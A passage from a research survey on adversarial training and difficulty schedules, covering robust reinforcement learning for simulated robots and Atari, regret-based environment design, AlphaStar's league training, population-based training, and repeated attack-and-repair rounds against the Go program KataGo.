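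The cause of the rest of the rise is less clear. Small networks scored 50%, while the leader, which has 94 layers and is 16 times the standard width, scored 75%. This gap suggests that size matters a great deal, but a ranking cannot separate size from the other things that changed with it, such as extra training pictures. The training loss mattered too. In the second table of Zhang and colleagues, TRADES, a 2019 method that trains on both unaltered and attacked pictures, scored 56.61% against 20-step PGD, on a network almost the same as the one that scored 45.80% with plain training. Adding their early-stopping rule to TRADES at 8/255 gave 55.98%, slightly less than TRADES alone, and training at 16/255 gave 57.12%.

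Schedules seem to contribute little compared with a change of loss, which made a difference of nearly eleven points. The best result for a schedule at a matched limit is still Dynamic's 2.9 points, and no later result links the rise to 75% to a growing number of attack steps. Pan's method uses a different kind of schedule, in which the attacker always takes one step but the penalties that keep the outputs on attacked and unaltered images similar grow linearly over training.

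## Control agents: widening the attacker's limits without making tasks impossible

Control agents, such as robot controllers and game-playing programs, make a series of decisions, each of which affects the situation they face next. They usually learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. They have no correct labels to learn from, and a robot that falls over on every attempt never receives the reward for walking, so too strong an attacker harms their training more than it harms an image classifier's. The risk is greater because trainers of control agents have mostly widened the attacker's limits, for example by letting it push harder, instead of giving it more search steps.

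### Forces on simulated robots

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) wanted controllers trained in a simulator to keep working on real machines, where mass and friction never quite match the simulation. They reasoned that an error in the simulated friction acts like an extra force on the robot's feet, so a controller that withstands many kinds of force should also cope with the error. They added an attacker that pushes the robot and receives the defender's reward with the sign reversed.

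Pinto and colleagues trained a defender and an attacker on five simulated tasks. In one, the defender balanced a pole on a cart while the attacker pushed the pole. In the others, the defender moved a body forward while the attacker pushed part of it: a swimmer's centre, a one-legged hopper's foot, a two-legged walker's feet, or a "half-cheetah's" torso and feet. The trainer froze the attacker while the defender learned for some iterations, then froze the defender while the attacker learned, and repeated the cycle. The attacker learned too because a defender could overfit to a fixed one. The maximum force stayed the same, so difficulty rose only as the attacker got better at using it. For example, when the cart was moving fast, the attacker pushed the pole in the direction of travel. The cart then had to speed up to save the pole, and risked running off the track. It could have countered a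 push the other way more easily, by slowing down.

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 controllers per task from different random starts. With no pushing at test time, the controllers that had trained against an attacker earned more reward on average on all four movement tasks. The gap was smaller between the best single controllers. Adversarial training raised the top score from 5,093 to 5,444 on the half-cheetah and from 5,418 to 5,854 on the walker, but lowered it slightly on the swimmer and the hopper. The defenders also coped better with changes in mass and friction, which the attacker had never controlled, and this gives some support to the idea of treating modelling errors as forces. Adversarial training also helped when a fresh attacker was trained against each finished defender. These attackers resembled the ones in training, so the test is weak evidence of how the defenders would handle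 pushes in other places.

Pinto and colleagues warn that large forces make learning unstable, and that an unreasonably strong attacker can always prevent the defender from doing the task. They give no rule for choosing the maximum force. According to *Taming the Adversary* (2026), even a reasonable maximum can fail, because the attacker may learn faster than the defender and become too aggressive for it. Adding more attackers does not necessarily solve this. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) got good results from a group of attackers when it updated only the few most damaging ones, but poor results when it updated them all.

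Raising the attacker's force slowly only delays the defender's failure if the final force is too large. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, let an attacker twist the joints of a hopper robot, and raised its limit from 10% to 100% of the robot's own strength over 300 iterations. The attacker saw only the time step, not the robot's position, but once it had full strength, it drove the defender's reward to zero and kept it there for the rest of training.

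### The Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum

Wu and Vorobeychik (2022), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum*, also raised the attacker's limit in steps, but added checks between steps. Their attacker changes what the defender sees. In four Atari games, it may alter every pixel of every frame by up to ε, the same rule as for image classifiers.

Wu and Vorobeychik's training attack searches for a change to the frame that leads a game-playing network to choose an action with a low long-term value, as estimated by a second copy of the network that is given the unaltered frame. The usual attack only aims to stop the network from choosing the action it ranks highest, which may do little harm because the second-best action is often nearly as good. To save time, Wu and Vorobeychik take a single gradient step from a random starting point.

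The schedule works as follows.

1. Start from a network that already resists small changes. Wu and Vorobeychik used one trained with RADIAL, a 2021 method that works with mathematical bounds on the effect of any permitted change. It was robust up to ε = 3/255.
2. Raise ε by 1/255 and train for 4.5 million frames. The limit rises gradually within the stage.
3. Run the stage again from the same starting network, for up to three runs in all (five on the game BankHeist).
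4. Score each resulting network by adding its reward without attacks to the average of its rewards at the new limit and the previous one. Keep the best network and discard the others.
5. Test the kept network at larger limits, and train next at the first limit where it falls short. On Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, falling short means scoring below 20.

Training is rerun because reinforcement learning results vary widely between runs, and one bad run would spoil every stage built on it. The score includes the reward without attacks because networks that played well without attacks were also more stable in later stages. If no run reaches the threshold, training still moves on with the best one, so the thresholds can only speed up the schedule.

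Wu and Vorobeychik compared a conservative version with an opportunistic one. The conservative version makes every rerun and never skips a limit. The opportunistic version stops rerunning once a network passes and skips every limit the network already withstands. They tested each network with four attacks and reported the lowest reward. The table gives the median of three repetitions at the largest limit tested in each game.

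| Training method | Pong, 25/255 | Freeway, 20/255 | BankHeist, 15/255 | RoadRunner, 15/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIAL | −21.0 | 7.9 | 0 | 0 |
| One fixed limit | −21.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rising limit, one run per stage | −21.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conservative | 21.0 | 17.4 | 250.5 | 6,335 |
| Opportunistic | 20.9 | 20.8 | 586.5 | 1,195 |
| Opportunistic, no attack | 21.0 | 34.0 | 1,307.5 | 44,275 |

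The gains were largest on Pong, where the best earlier method tolerated changes of up to 5/255, while all six networks from the two new versions scored at least 20.1 at 25/255. On Freeway, an older method, SA-DQN, came close with 20.0. A hybrid that trained on RADIAL's bounds in the early stages and on attacks in the later ones did best on the other two games. It scored 961.5 on BankHeist and 25,325 on RoadRunner, though from only one run each.

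Testing with several attacks exposed a weakness that PGD alone would have missed. One RoadRunner network, trained on RADIAL's bounds with a rising limit, scored 41,045 under 30-step PGD at 15/255, the same as its score without an attack. A one-step attack with 1,000 random starting points cut this to 6,350. PGD had failed because the network's gradients were masked. However, all four attacks choose their changes frame by frame. Wu and Vorobeychik did not train an attacker that could plan over a whole game, as Pinto and colleagues' attackers could, so the Pong result may not hold against one.

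### What the schedule contributed

The table suggests that a rising limit is useless without the reruns, but the comparison is confounded because the networks in the third row started from ordinary training, while the conservative and opportunistic ones started from RADIAL.

The networks that trained on RADIAL's bounds throughout give a fairer test of the reruns, because they all had the same starting point. On BankHeist at 10/255, three repetitions with reruns scored 1,223.5, 1,200.5 and 1,161, while three without scored 1,243, 59.5 and 198.5. The reruns prevented very low scores but did not raise the best score.

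The rising limit seems to help by itself when the attacker's changes are small. On RoadRunner at 5/255, three networks trained with a rising limit scored between 37,745 and 40,235, while nine trained at a fixed limit scored between 375 and 22,430. At 10/255, two of the three rising-limit networks scored almost nothing. The rising-limit networks also trained for 15 stages instead of one, so part of their advantage may come from the longer training.

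Results on two other games were mixed. On Jumper, the opportunistic schedule reached 40/255 in four stages and scored 5.97 to 7.84 at that limit, compared with 3.52 to 4.01 for training at 40/255 from the start. On FruitBot, the schedule made almost no difference. Training on both games used a more stable learning algorithm, and one run per stage was enough. Some FruitBot runs had to stop early, when the one-step attack no longer found harmful perturbations but 30-step PGD still did. Further training against the one-step attack would have reduced robustness, much as in the catastrophic overfitting of image classifiers.

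The reruns take a long time. The conservative version needed 66 training runs on Pong at about 12 hours each, or 33 days on one graphics card, while the opportunistic version needed about 19 runs. Wu and Vorobeychik attribute the savings to skipping, but there were only 22 stages, so stopping the reruns early could have saved most of that time without any skipping. They also report that skipping usually improved robustness, but on RoadRunner at 15/255, every skipping run scored below every conservative one.

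### Regret as a measure of difficulty

Someone still has to choose the largest ε or force. Dennis and colleagues avoided this choice by changing the attacker's reward. Their attacker designs the environment in which the defender trains, such as a maze on a 15 × 15 grid, where it places the defender, the goal and up to 50 blocks. An attacker rewarded for lowering the defender's score will wall off the goal. In their method, PAIRED, a helper agent attempts the same maze, and the attacker's reward is the helper's score minus the defender's. This difference estimates regret, which is how much better the defender could have done.

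| Maze | Helper's score | Defender's score | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Easy | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Hard but solvable | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

An agent that reaches the goal scores 1 minus 0.9 times the share of the permitted time it used, so a score of 0.8 means it arrived after about 22% of that time. PAIRED uses the helper's best score and the defender's average score, so the defender's 0.2 could come from one success at 0.8 and three failures.

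The time bonus also favours small steps in difficulty. Suppose the defender fails both a short maze, on which the helper scores 0.9, and a long one, on which the helper scores 0.6. The attacker gets a higher reward for the short maze, so it has a reason to build the easiest maze that the defender cannot yet solve. Once the defender can solve short mazes, the attacker is no longer rewarded for them and has to build longer ones.

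Minimising the largest regret also gives more sensible behaviour than maximising the lowest score. Suppose policy A scores 0 in two environments, while policy B scores 100 in one and −1 in the other. Maximising the lowest score selects A. Minimising the largest regret selects B, because B's largest regret is 1 and A's is 100. Dennis and colleagues proved that when outcomes divide clearly into success and failure, and some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, minimising the largest regret finds such a policy.

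Defenders trained with PAIRED solved Labyrinth, a maze designed by people, in 40% of trials and a harder one, called Maze, in 18%. Defenders whose attacker only tried to lower their score solved them in 10% and 0% of trials, and those trained on random mazes solved neither. On the hopper, the PAIRED attacker kept the task possible after the limit on its strength reached 100%, and the defender coped better with changes in mass and friction.

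### When the estimate is wrong

The helper stands in for the best possible player, but it may play far worse. If both agents fail a solvable maze, the attacker earns nothing, just as it would for an impossible one. Dennis and colleagues worried that if the helper stopped improving, it would limit how complex the mazes could become. They tried drawing the helper from a population and letting whichever agent was currently better act as the helper, but both variants did worse than the original.

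The method also needs some solvable mazes at the start. In another version, the attacker filled the grid square by square, and the defenders ended up solving mazes with paths of about 2 steps instead of 15. Dennis and colleagues suspect that an untrained attacker mostly built impossible mazes this way, which left all three agents with nothing to learn from. The estimate is also noisy because it depends on the luck of two agents. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) kept the helper and added, among other fixes, a bonus for varied behaviour. With these changes, PAIRED performed about as well as methods that replay useful earlier environments.

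Other methods drop the helper and estimate regret from the defender's own results. *TRACED* (2025) describes two such estimates. Positive value loss averages the amounts by which results exceeded the defender's predictions, and maximum Monte Carlo treats the highest score so far on a level as the best possible score. However, *No Regrets* found that practical estimates like these correlated with the defender's success rate but not with regret. Training on levels that the defender sometimes solves, scored by p(1 − p), where p is the defender's success rate on the level, worked better in several pass-or-fail tasks.

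Training can stall even when regret is measured exactly. In a maze with two identical corridors and a goal at the end of one, the best route goes straight to the goal, but no defender can know in advance which corridor to take, so some regret always remains. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker can keep choosing such levels after the defender has done all it can on them, even though the defender could still improve on others. The paper's algorithm, ReMiDi, keeps the limit on the largest regret while the defender continues learning on the other levels.

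*An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) adds that a level with much room for improvement may still teach the defender nothing. It presents p(1 − p) as the main alternative, and *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) adopts the same score. This score needs no helper, but it gives zero to solvable levels that the defender always fails, and it lacks the worst-case guarantee that made regret attractive.

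### Robots and drones in 2025 and 2026

Simple schedules are still in use. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025), on keeping drones out of each other's way, raises the attack's strength by a fixed amount after a set number of episodes. At each new strength, training also keeps the spread of errors in the defender's critic, a network that predicts future reward, close to what it was at the previous strength. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) compares three schedules for the probability that the attacker acts: one fixed, one that rises steadily and one that follows the defender's performance. It finds that training under attack can leave the defender with too little practice in normal conditions, and it favours adjusting the probability during training to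 balance practice with and without attacks.

Two papers from 2026 limit the attacker according to how its attacks affect the defender. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets a separate limit for each situation so that the defender can still recover a chosen share of the gap between worst-case and normal reward. If a robot could earn 100 undisturbed and 20 under the worst attack, a share of one half would keep 60 achievable. A robot in mid-jump might then face weaker pushes than one standing firmly, whereas a single maximum force would set the same limit for both.

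*Taming the Adversary* divides the defender's total cost by the total squared size of the disturbances. Doubling every disturbance quadruples the denominator, so it benefits the attacker only if the cost more than quadruples. Earlier methods discouraged large disturbances by subtracting a penalty, and someone had to choose how heavily to weight it against the damage done. The ratio removes the need for that weight.

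## StarCraft: choosing opponents by win rate

In a two-player game, the rules limit what the attacker can do, so the trainer doesn't have to choose a largest force or a largest ε. Difficulty depends on which opponents the agent meets. The simplest choice is self-play against the agent's own latest copy, which is always about as strong as the agent. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the strategy game StarCraft II, instead drew many of its opponents from a large pool, according to how often it beat them. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues chose this method because an agent can keep beating its latest opponent without getting any better (*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, 2019).

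### Going round in circles

Suppose the first version of a rock-paper-scissors agent always plays rock. A second version trained against it learns to play paper, a third trained against the second learns scissors, and a fourth trained against the third learns rock again. Each version beats the previous one every time, so the trainer sees perfect results, but after three rounds of training the agent is back where it started. The agent also forgets what it learned earlier, since the third version loses to the rock player that the second version beat.

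Fictitious play, which G. W. Brown described in 1951, avoids this by having the agent choose the best response to the average of all past opponents. After one rock and one paper, the best response is still paper, which wins half the time and draws the other half, while scissors wins half and loses half. Scissors becomes better only once paper makes up more than two-thirds of past moves. Over time the past moves approach a third of each, which is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

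This guarantee covers the mixture of past versions, not the newest one. In rock-paper-scissors, the newest version still plays a single move, so anyone who knows that move can beat it. A trainer who keeps only the newest agent therefore can't be sure it has low exploitability, which is how well an opponent does when it trains specifically against a fixed agent.

StarCraft II has many cycles of this kind. Players gather resources, build armies and fight on a map where they see only what is near their own units. An army that beats one strategy may lose to another. Each player picks one of three "races" with different units, one of which is Protoss. Vinyals and colleagues looked at Protoss-against-Protoss matches among the players that AlphaStar's training produced, and counted about 3,000,000 rock-paper-scissors cycles in which each player beat the next at least 70% of the time.

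Agents based on language models can also overfit to their own copies. *PillagerBench* (2025) had an agent play 20 episodes against an identical copy in two Minecraft team games, and tested it along the way against built-in opponents. Its average points difference improved from −8 to −1.8 after 15 episodes in the game where the opponent's strategy mattered little, but fell from 3 to −5.2 after 20 episodes in the game where it mattered a lot.

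### AlphaStar's league

AlphaStar's agents first learned to imitate human play from 971,000 recorded games, which was enough to beat 84% of ranked human players. They then trained in a league, a growing pool of frozen copies saved during training. Twelve agents trained at once for 44 days and added almost 900 copies to the pool. The main agents were the defenders, and two kinds of exploiter agents were attackers trained to find weaknesses.

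| Agent | Opponents | When a copy joins the pool | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent (one per race) | 35% current main agents, 50% all past players, 15% past main exploiters and old main agents it can no longer beat | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| Main exploiter (one per race) | Current main agents, or their past copies | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | Every time a copy joins |
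| League exploiter (two per race) | All past players | After beating every player in the pool in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | 25% chance when a copy joins |

A reset returns an exploiter to what it had learned from human games, so it has to search for a weakness again instead of refining its last attack. Exploiters can find narrow strategies that are easy to beat once an opponent knows them, but this does no harm because only the main agents play people after training.

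The 15% share of matches in the first row helps prevent forgetting. If a main agent has no forgotten opponents or strong exploiters to revisit, it uses those matches for self-play.

Training also adjusts the difficulty of the attackers' opponents. A newly reset main exploiter may lose almost every game against the current main agents and learn very little. While its win rate against them is below 20%, it plays half its matches against earlier copies of the main agents, chosen to be near its own level.

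### Two sampling rules

Drawing past players uniformly, as fictitious self-play does, wastes many games on players the agent already beats nearly every time. Vinyals and colleagues call their alternative prioritised fictitious self-play. It picks player B with probability

$$P(B) = \frac{f(x_B)}{\sum_{C} f(x_C)}$$

where x_B is the agent's win rate against B, and the sum runs over all the candidates C. The default weighting is f(x) = (1 − x)^p, which favours the hardest opponents, and more strongly when p is larger. The alternative is f(x) = x(1 − x), which favours opponents near the agent's own level. This is the same product that measures the variance of a pass-or-fail reward.

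Suppose the pool has three players, and the agent beats them in 90%, 50% and 20% of games. With p = 2, the weights under the first rule are 0.1² = 0.01, 0.5² = 0.25 and 0.8² = 0.64, which add up to 0.90. Under the second rule they are 0.09, 0.25 and 0.16, which add up to 0.50.

| Agent's win rate | Uniform | (1 − x)² | x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 33% | 1% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 28% | 50% |
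| 0.2 | 33% | 71% | 32% |

The default rule matters most when a single exploiter finds a rare weakness. Suppose the agent beats 99 past players in 95% of games but beats one exploiter in only 5%. Its average win rate is still high, at 94%, and a uniform draw would pick the exploiter in only 1% of matches. With p = 2, the default rule picks it in 78% of them. The rule therefore comes closer to the min-max objective, because the agent has to improve against its hardest opponent to make progress.

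The drawback is that an opponent the agent never beats gets the largest weight, and the agent may learn nothing from those losses. The second rule gives such an opponent a weight of zero. AlphaStar used the second rule for the main exploiters and for main agents that were struggling.

### Removing parts of the league

Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts separately in shorter runs on one map, with Protoss playing Protoss. They gave each main agent an Elo rating, which estimates playing strength from results against a set of test opponents. On this scale, a program that does nothing scored 0 and the game's built-in "elite" bot scored 603. To measure forgetting, they also recorded the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

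| Opponents in training | Rating | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| Past players, drawn uniformly | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past players, prioritised | 1,273 | 70% |
| Latest copy only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half latest copy, half prioritised | 1,540 | 71% |

At a typical point in training, at least one earlier version could beat the pure self-play agent more often than not. A trainer who looked only at ratings would have seen little reason to add past players as opponents, because pure self-play came within 21 points of the best rating. Training only against past players prevented the weakness against earlier versions but made learning much slower.

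Adding exploiters raised the rating more than the choice between self-play and the mixture did. Main agents alone reached 1,540, adding main exploiters brought them to 1,693, and adding league exploiters brought them to 1,824. A second score, which compares whole leagues when each uses its best mixture of players against the other's, rose from 6% to 35% to 62% with the same additions. These results may overstate the benefit of exploiters, because the larger leagues had more agents learning at once and so presumably used more computation, and because the test opponents included 20 league exploiters from the full run.

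Human data made the biggest difference. An agent trained without it scored 149, well below the built-in bot. The league improved agents that could already play in many ways, and it is unclear how well it would have worked with agents trained from scratch.

In anonymous online games, the final main agents ranked above 99.8% of active human players and reached Grandmaster, the top level, with all three races. Vinyals and colleagues point out that these games did not directly test whether someone could learn to exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly. The closest test came from the main exploiters, which resemble new attackers because they repeatedly start over. The exploiters' performance declined as training went on, which suggests that weaknesses were getting harder to find. The main agents also improved against 17 held-out opponents trained to follow particular human strategies. But each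 exploiter had at most 4 billion steps to attack defenders that were still changing, so neither result shows what an attacker with more time could do to the finished agents.

### Leagues on smaller budgets

The league depends on the exploiters finding different strategies, which they may fail to do with less computation. In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) rebuilt AlphaStar's league at Tencent, generating games at 1/73 of the original speed. In several attempts, the main agent settled within days on one of two simple early attacks, and the whole league produced only a few types of unit. Han and colleagues suspected that the cause was too little exploration.

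They responded by making the attackers different from the start. They split the human games by unit type or strategy, trained a separate agent on each part, and used these agents as starting points for exploiters. Other exploiters started from old ones that had not reached their full strength. The revised system also used hand-written rules to teach the main agent basic game logic. After 57 days, its agents beat two Master-level players 11–0 and 13–0, and two Grandmasters 7–0 and 4–1. The system played only one race on one map, and the match results don't show how much of its strength came from the new exploiters and how much from the rules. Wallace and colleagues varied the defenders instead. They trained their language-model attacker against several at once and found that its attacks became more diverse.

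Exploiters also become the bottleneck in training, because a stronger main agent takes longer to beat. *Minimax Exploiter* (Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues, 2024) uses the main agent's own network to adjust the exploiter's reward after each move. The reward goes up if the network rates the main agent's position as bad and down if it rates it as good. This sped up learning in tic-tac-toe, Connect 4 and a boxing game, although in boxing a simple reward for landing punches worked better.

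The hint requires access to the defender's internals, which a trainer has but an outside attacker may not. It could also steer the exploiter away from some of the most valuable blind spots, which are often positions that the defender wrongly considers safe. In Connect 4, against an opponent that looked only three moves ahead, an exploiter that learned from the hint alone got stuck at an average score of about −0.75, where −1 means losing every game. Bairamian and colleagues therefore gave the hint a small weight.

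Some newer systems use simpler pools. *AlphaExploitem* (2026), on poker, keeps a fixed number of players and replaces the lowest-rated one when a new agent has a higher rating. A pool of only the best players might leave the agent unprepared for odd or weak styles, so training also uses a separate store of older copies and a set of hand-written players with deliberate flaws. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends prioritised sampling because uniform sampling wastes games on opponents that are too weak or too strong, which is the same reason Vinyals and colleagues give.

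### Fresh attackers against population-trained agents

If varied opponents make an agent more robust, a new attacker should have more trouble beating it. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues studied this in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020), using simulated robots like those of Pinto and colleagues. They give the example of a robot learning to walk east while an attacker controls the wind. If the attacker always blows from the north, the robot learns to lean north, and it may fall when the wind stops or comes from the south. With several attackers, leaning against one leaves the robot open to another, so it has to learn to walk carefully.

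Vinitsky and colleagues draw one attacker uniformly at random from a population for each training episode. The attackers differ only in their random starting points and the episodes they play. Vinitsky and colleagues report that training against a single attacker did not reliably improve robustness and left the robot highly exploitable by new attackers, while training against a population made it robust to them. However, Czempin and Gleave (2022) point out in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* that these new attackers were held-out ones from other training runs, not newly trained ones.

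Czempin and Gleave trained new attackers and counted how many steps each needed before it outperformed the defender. In earlier work, attackers had beaten self-play agents in simulated robot contests after training for only 3% as long as those agents, sometimes by falling over and curling into a ball. Retraining a defender against one of these attackers protected it from that attacker but not from a new one.

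In Laser Tag, a game in which two players score by hitting each other with a beam, the defenders trained for 25 million steps. Attackers needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to outperform the defenders trained by self-play. Training defenders against populations of 20, 40, 60 and 80 opponents generally raised the number of steps attackers needed, though the gains shrank as the population grew. With 80 opponents, attackers needed almost twice as many steps as they did against self-play defenders.

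This took a lot of computation because every opponent trained for as long as the defender. Training took 81 × 25 million steps, or about 2 billion, and the attacker then needed perhaps 15 million more steps. Czempin and Gleave argue that the extra computation can still be worthwhile if the defender's owner can limit how often outsiders play against it.

Attackers that kept training up to 50 million steps did outperform the population-trained defenders on average. The attackers' average results against the self-play defenders got worse after 20 million steps, so self-play was the more robust method by this measure. Czempin and Gleave suspect that attacker training was unstable against the self-play defenders, which also varied widely in how easy they were to beat.

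In their other game, Simple Push, training against two opponents worked as well as training against 16. An attacker needed at least as many training steps as the defender to outperform it, and even with twice as many, its lead was small. Czempin and Gleave attribute the difference between the two games to the number of broad strategies each allows, which is small in Simple Push. If they are right, a game like StarCraft may need a large population of opponents.

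*FightLadder* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2024) tested a league directly, in the fighting game Street Fighter II. The agents saw only the screen and had no human games to learn from. All the two-player methods except the simplest started from an agent trained against the game's hardest built-in opponent. Li and colleagues then trained a new attacker against the best agent from each method until the attacker stopped improving. The table gives results for the left-hand and right-hand fighter. PSRO (policy-space response oracles) is another population method, which repeatedly trains a new agent against a mixture of earlier ones.

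| Training method | Steps (millions) | Best rating | Fresh attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in opponent only | not given | not given | 0.99 / 0.99 |
| Two agents learning at once | 46 / 46 | 1,082 / 1,164 | 0.96 / 0.91 |
| Fictitious self-play | 262 / 244 | 1,079 / 1,150 | 1.00 / 0.95 |
| PSRO | 176 / 161 | 1,262 / 1,517 | 0.97 / 0.88 |
| League | 647 / 630 | 1,682 / 1,503 | 0.94 / 0.94 |

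The league's agents were rated hundreds of points higher than two agents that simply learned at the same time, and training them took about 14 times as many steps. Yet newly trained attackers beat both kinds of agent about equally often. People could also beat the trained agents fairly consistently by defending and timing low kicks well. Attackers won 99% of games against the starting agent, so Li and colleagues conclude that methods such as the league and PSRO can improve robustness. They are right, but an agent that loses 94% of its games to a trained attacker is hardly robust.

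Plain self-play has sometimes done better than this. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained an agent by self-play on a three-player version of Liar's Poker, a bluffing game, and tested copies saved at different points in training against new attackers. The attackers earned about 1.0 per round against an early copy and about 0.25 against later ones. The 0.25 is a lower bound on how much the later copies can lose, because a better attacker might earn more. The game is far smaller than Street Fighter, which probably makes it easier for self-play to cover the possible strategies.

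The Street Fighter result does not show that AlphaStar was just as exploitable. AlphaStar started from nearly a million human games and trained on a far larger scale, while the Street Fighter league's best right-hand agent was rated below the built-in opponent. But skill alone is not enough protection, since trained attackers have also beaten Go programs that play better than any human.

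## Go: repeated rounds of attack and repair

KataGo, which is open source and learned by self-play, is the best-studied of these Go programs. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then examines possible continuations. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before it moves. They estimate that the KataGo networks of late 2023 and 2024 play better than any human with as few as 64 visits.

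In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker that won 97% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 72% at ten million. The attacker loses to human amateurs, and its training took about a tenth as much computation as KataGo's. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to carry out the same attack by hand.

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually of 19 × 19 points. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. In the cyclic attack, the attacker leaves a small group of stones where KataGo will surround it. The surrounding stones form a closed ring, which the attacker then encloses from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the few stones inside it, as an amateur would do without much thought. But its network rates the ring as safe, so it plays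 elsewhere until the attacker can capture the whole ring. Extra search helps only to a limited extent because KataGo can make the losing mistake many moves before the capture.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways of fixing this. Their threat model lets the attacker query the defender's network on any position but not see its weights. Each attacker trains against a frozen copy of the defender and uses the queries to predict the defender's replies. The attacker's training is also staged. It usually starts against a defender that barely searches, and the defender's search visits double once the attacker wins about 75% of games (90% at the higher settings, where games take more compute).

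### Training on hand-built positions

KataGo's developer, David Wu, began the first repair. Since December 2022, some of KataGo's self-play games have started from hand-written positions containing rings. The share grew from 0.08% to a few tenths of a percent as Go players online found new kinds of ring. By May 2023, KataGo playing without search beat the original attacker in 94% of games, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attack project's website.

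Each time, further training made the attacks work again. The table counts only the new training for each attacker, not the training of any earlier attacker it started from. A GPU-day is one V100 graphics card running for one day.

| KataGo network | Attacker | New training (GPU-days) | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the repair | Original | 2,223 | 97% at 4,096 visits |
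| May 2023 | Retrained original | 1,155 | 47% at 4,096 |
| December 2023 | "Continuous" | 1,098 | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 |
| December 2023 | "Gift" | 1,697 | 91% at 512 |
| May 2024 | "Big" | 293 | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 |

All of these attackers use rings except the gift attacker, which exploits a rule against repeating an earlier board position. KataGo gives away two stones, expecting to capture one back, but the rule forbids the recapture, and a group of the attacker's stones that looked dead survives. Wu found that the network's outputs did not change with the version of the rule in force. He suspects that the network overgeneralised, because the same shape is common in ordinary games and nearly always harmless there. He gave this account in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary of their work. The blind spot is only two or three moves deep, so more search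 soon exposes it.

In February 2024, Wu added positions from the continuous and gift attackers to KataGo's training. By May, the continuous attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker lost all 200 test games at 512 visits. The big attacker, which builds a larger, oblong ring, then needed less new training than any of the others. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, copied its method by hand and beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt.

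KataGo's repair was mild, since well over 99% of its self-play games had nothing to do with rings. The repair's failure is therefore weak evidence about what a more intensive effort could achieve.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues used iterated adversarial training, starting from the June 2022 network and the original attacker. They ran nine rounds of two phases each.

1. The defender trains against a frozen copy of the latest attacker in 18% of its games and plays itself in the rest. Training stops when its win rate against the attacker levels off.
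2. The attacker continues from its previous version and trains against the new, frozen defender.

The researchers chose 18% attack data after preliminary tests in which a larger share often weakened the defender's ordinary play and a smaller share slowed its learning. The defender searched at 300 visits throughout. In the first four rounds, the attacker warmed up on half-trained versions of the new defender. From the fifth round, it trained directly against the finished defender at 4 visits. The rule for stopping the attacker's training varied.

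| Round | Defender's GPU-days | Attacker's GPU-days | Most visits the attacker trained against | Why the attacker's training stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 | Games had become slow to generate |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 | Games had become slow to generate |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 | It won 75% of training games |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 | Slow progress |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 | Slow progress |
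| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 | Rough limit on training steps |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 | Same limit, extended when progress sped up |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 | Rough limit on training steps |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 | No fixed criterion; longer run for the final test |

Round 4 shows why the attacker needed a schedule of gradually stronger defenders. When the attacker moved from a half-trained defender to the finished one, which searched with 64 visits, it won only 3% of games and did not seem to be improving. After the researchers cut the defender's search to 4 visits, the attacker began to learn again. They think they could have saved 420 GPU-days by starting the finished defender at 4 visits.

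The defender learned to resist every attacker it trained against. In each round it soon won more than 95% of games against the latest attacker at 256 visits, though it rarely reached 100% and still lost often with very little search. It also stayed resistant to earlier attackers, probably because the games from all previous rounds remained in its training data. Its ordinary play became slightly weaker, and the original network beat the final defender in 66% of games at 4,096 visits.

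The final defender performed differently against new attackers. Tseng and colleagues tested it against the attacker from round 9, which no defender had trained against, and two fresh attackers that had never played the intermediate defenders.

| Attacker | Starting point | New training (GPU-days) | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 9 | Round 8 attacker | 1,005 | not given | 59% | 42% |
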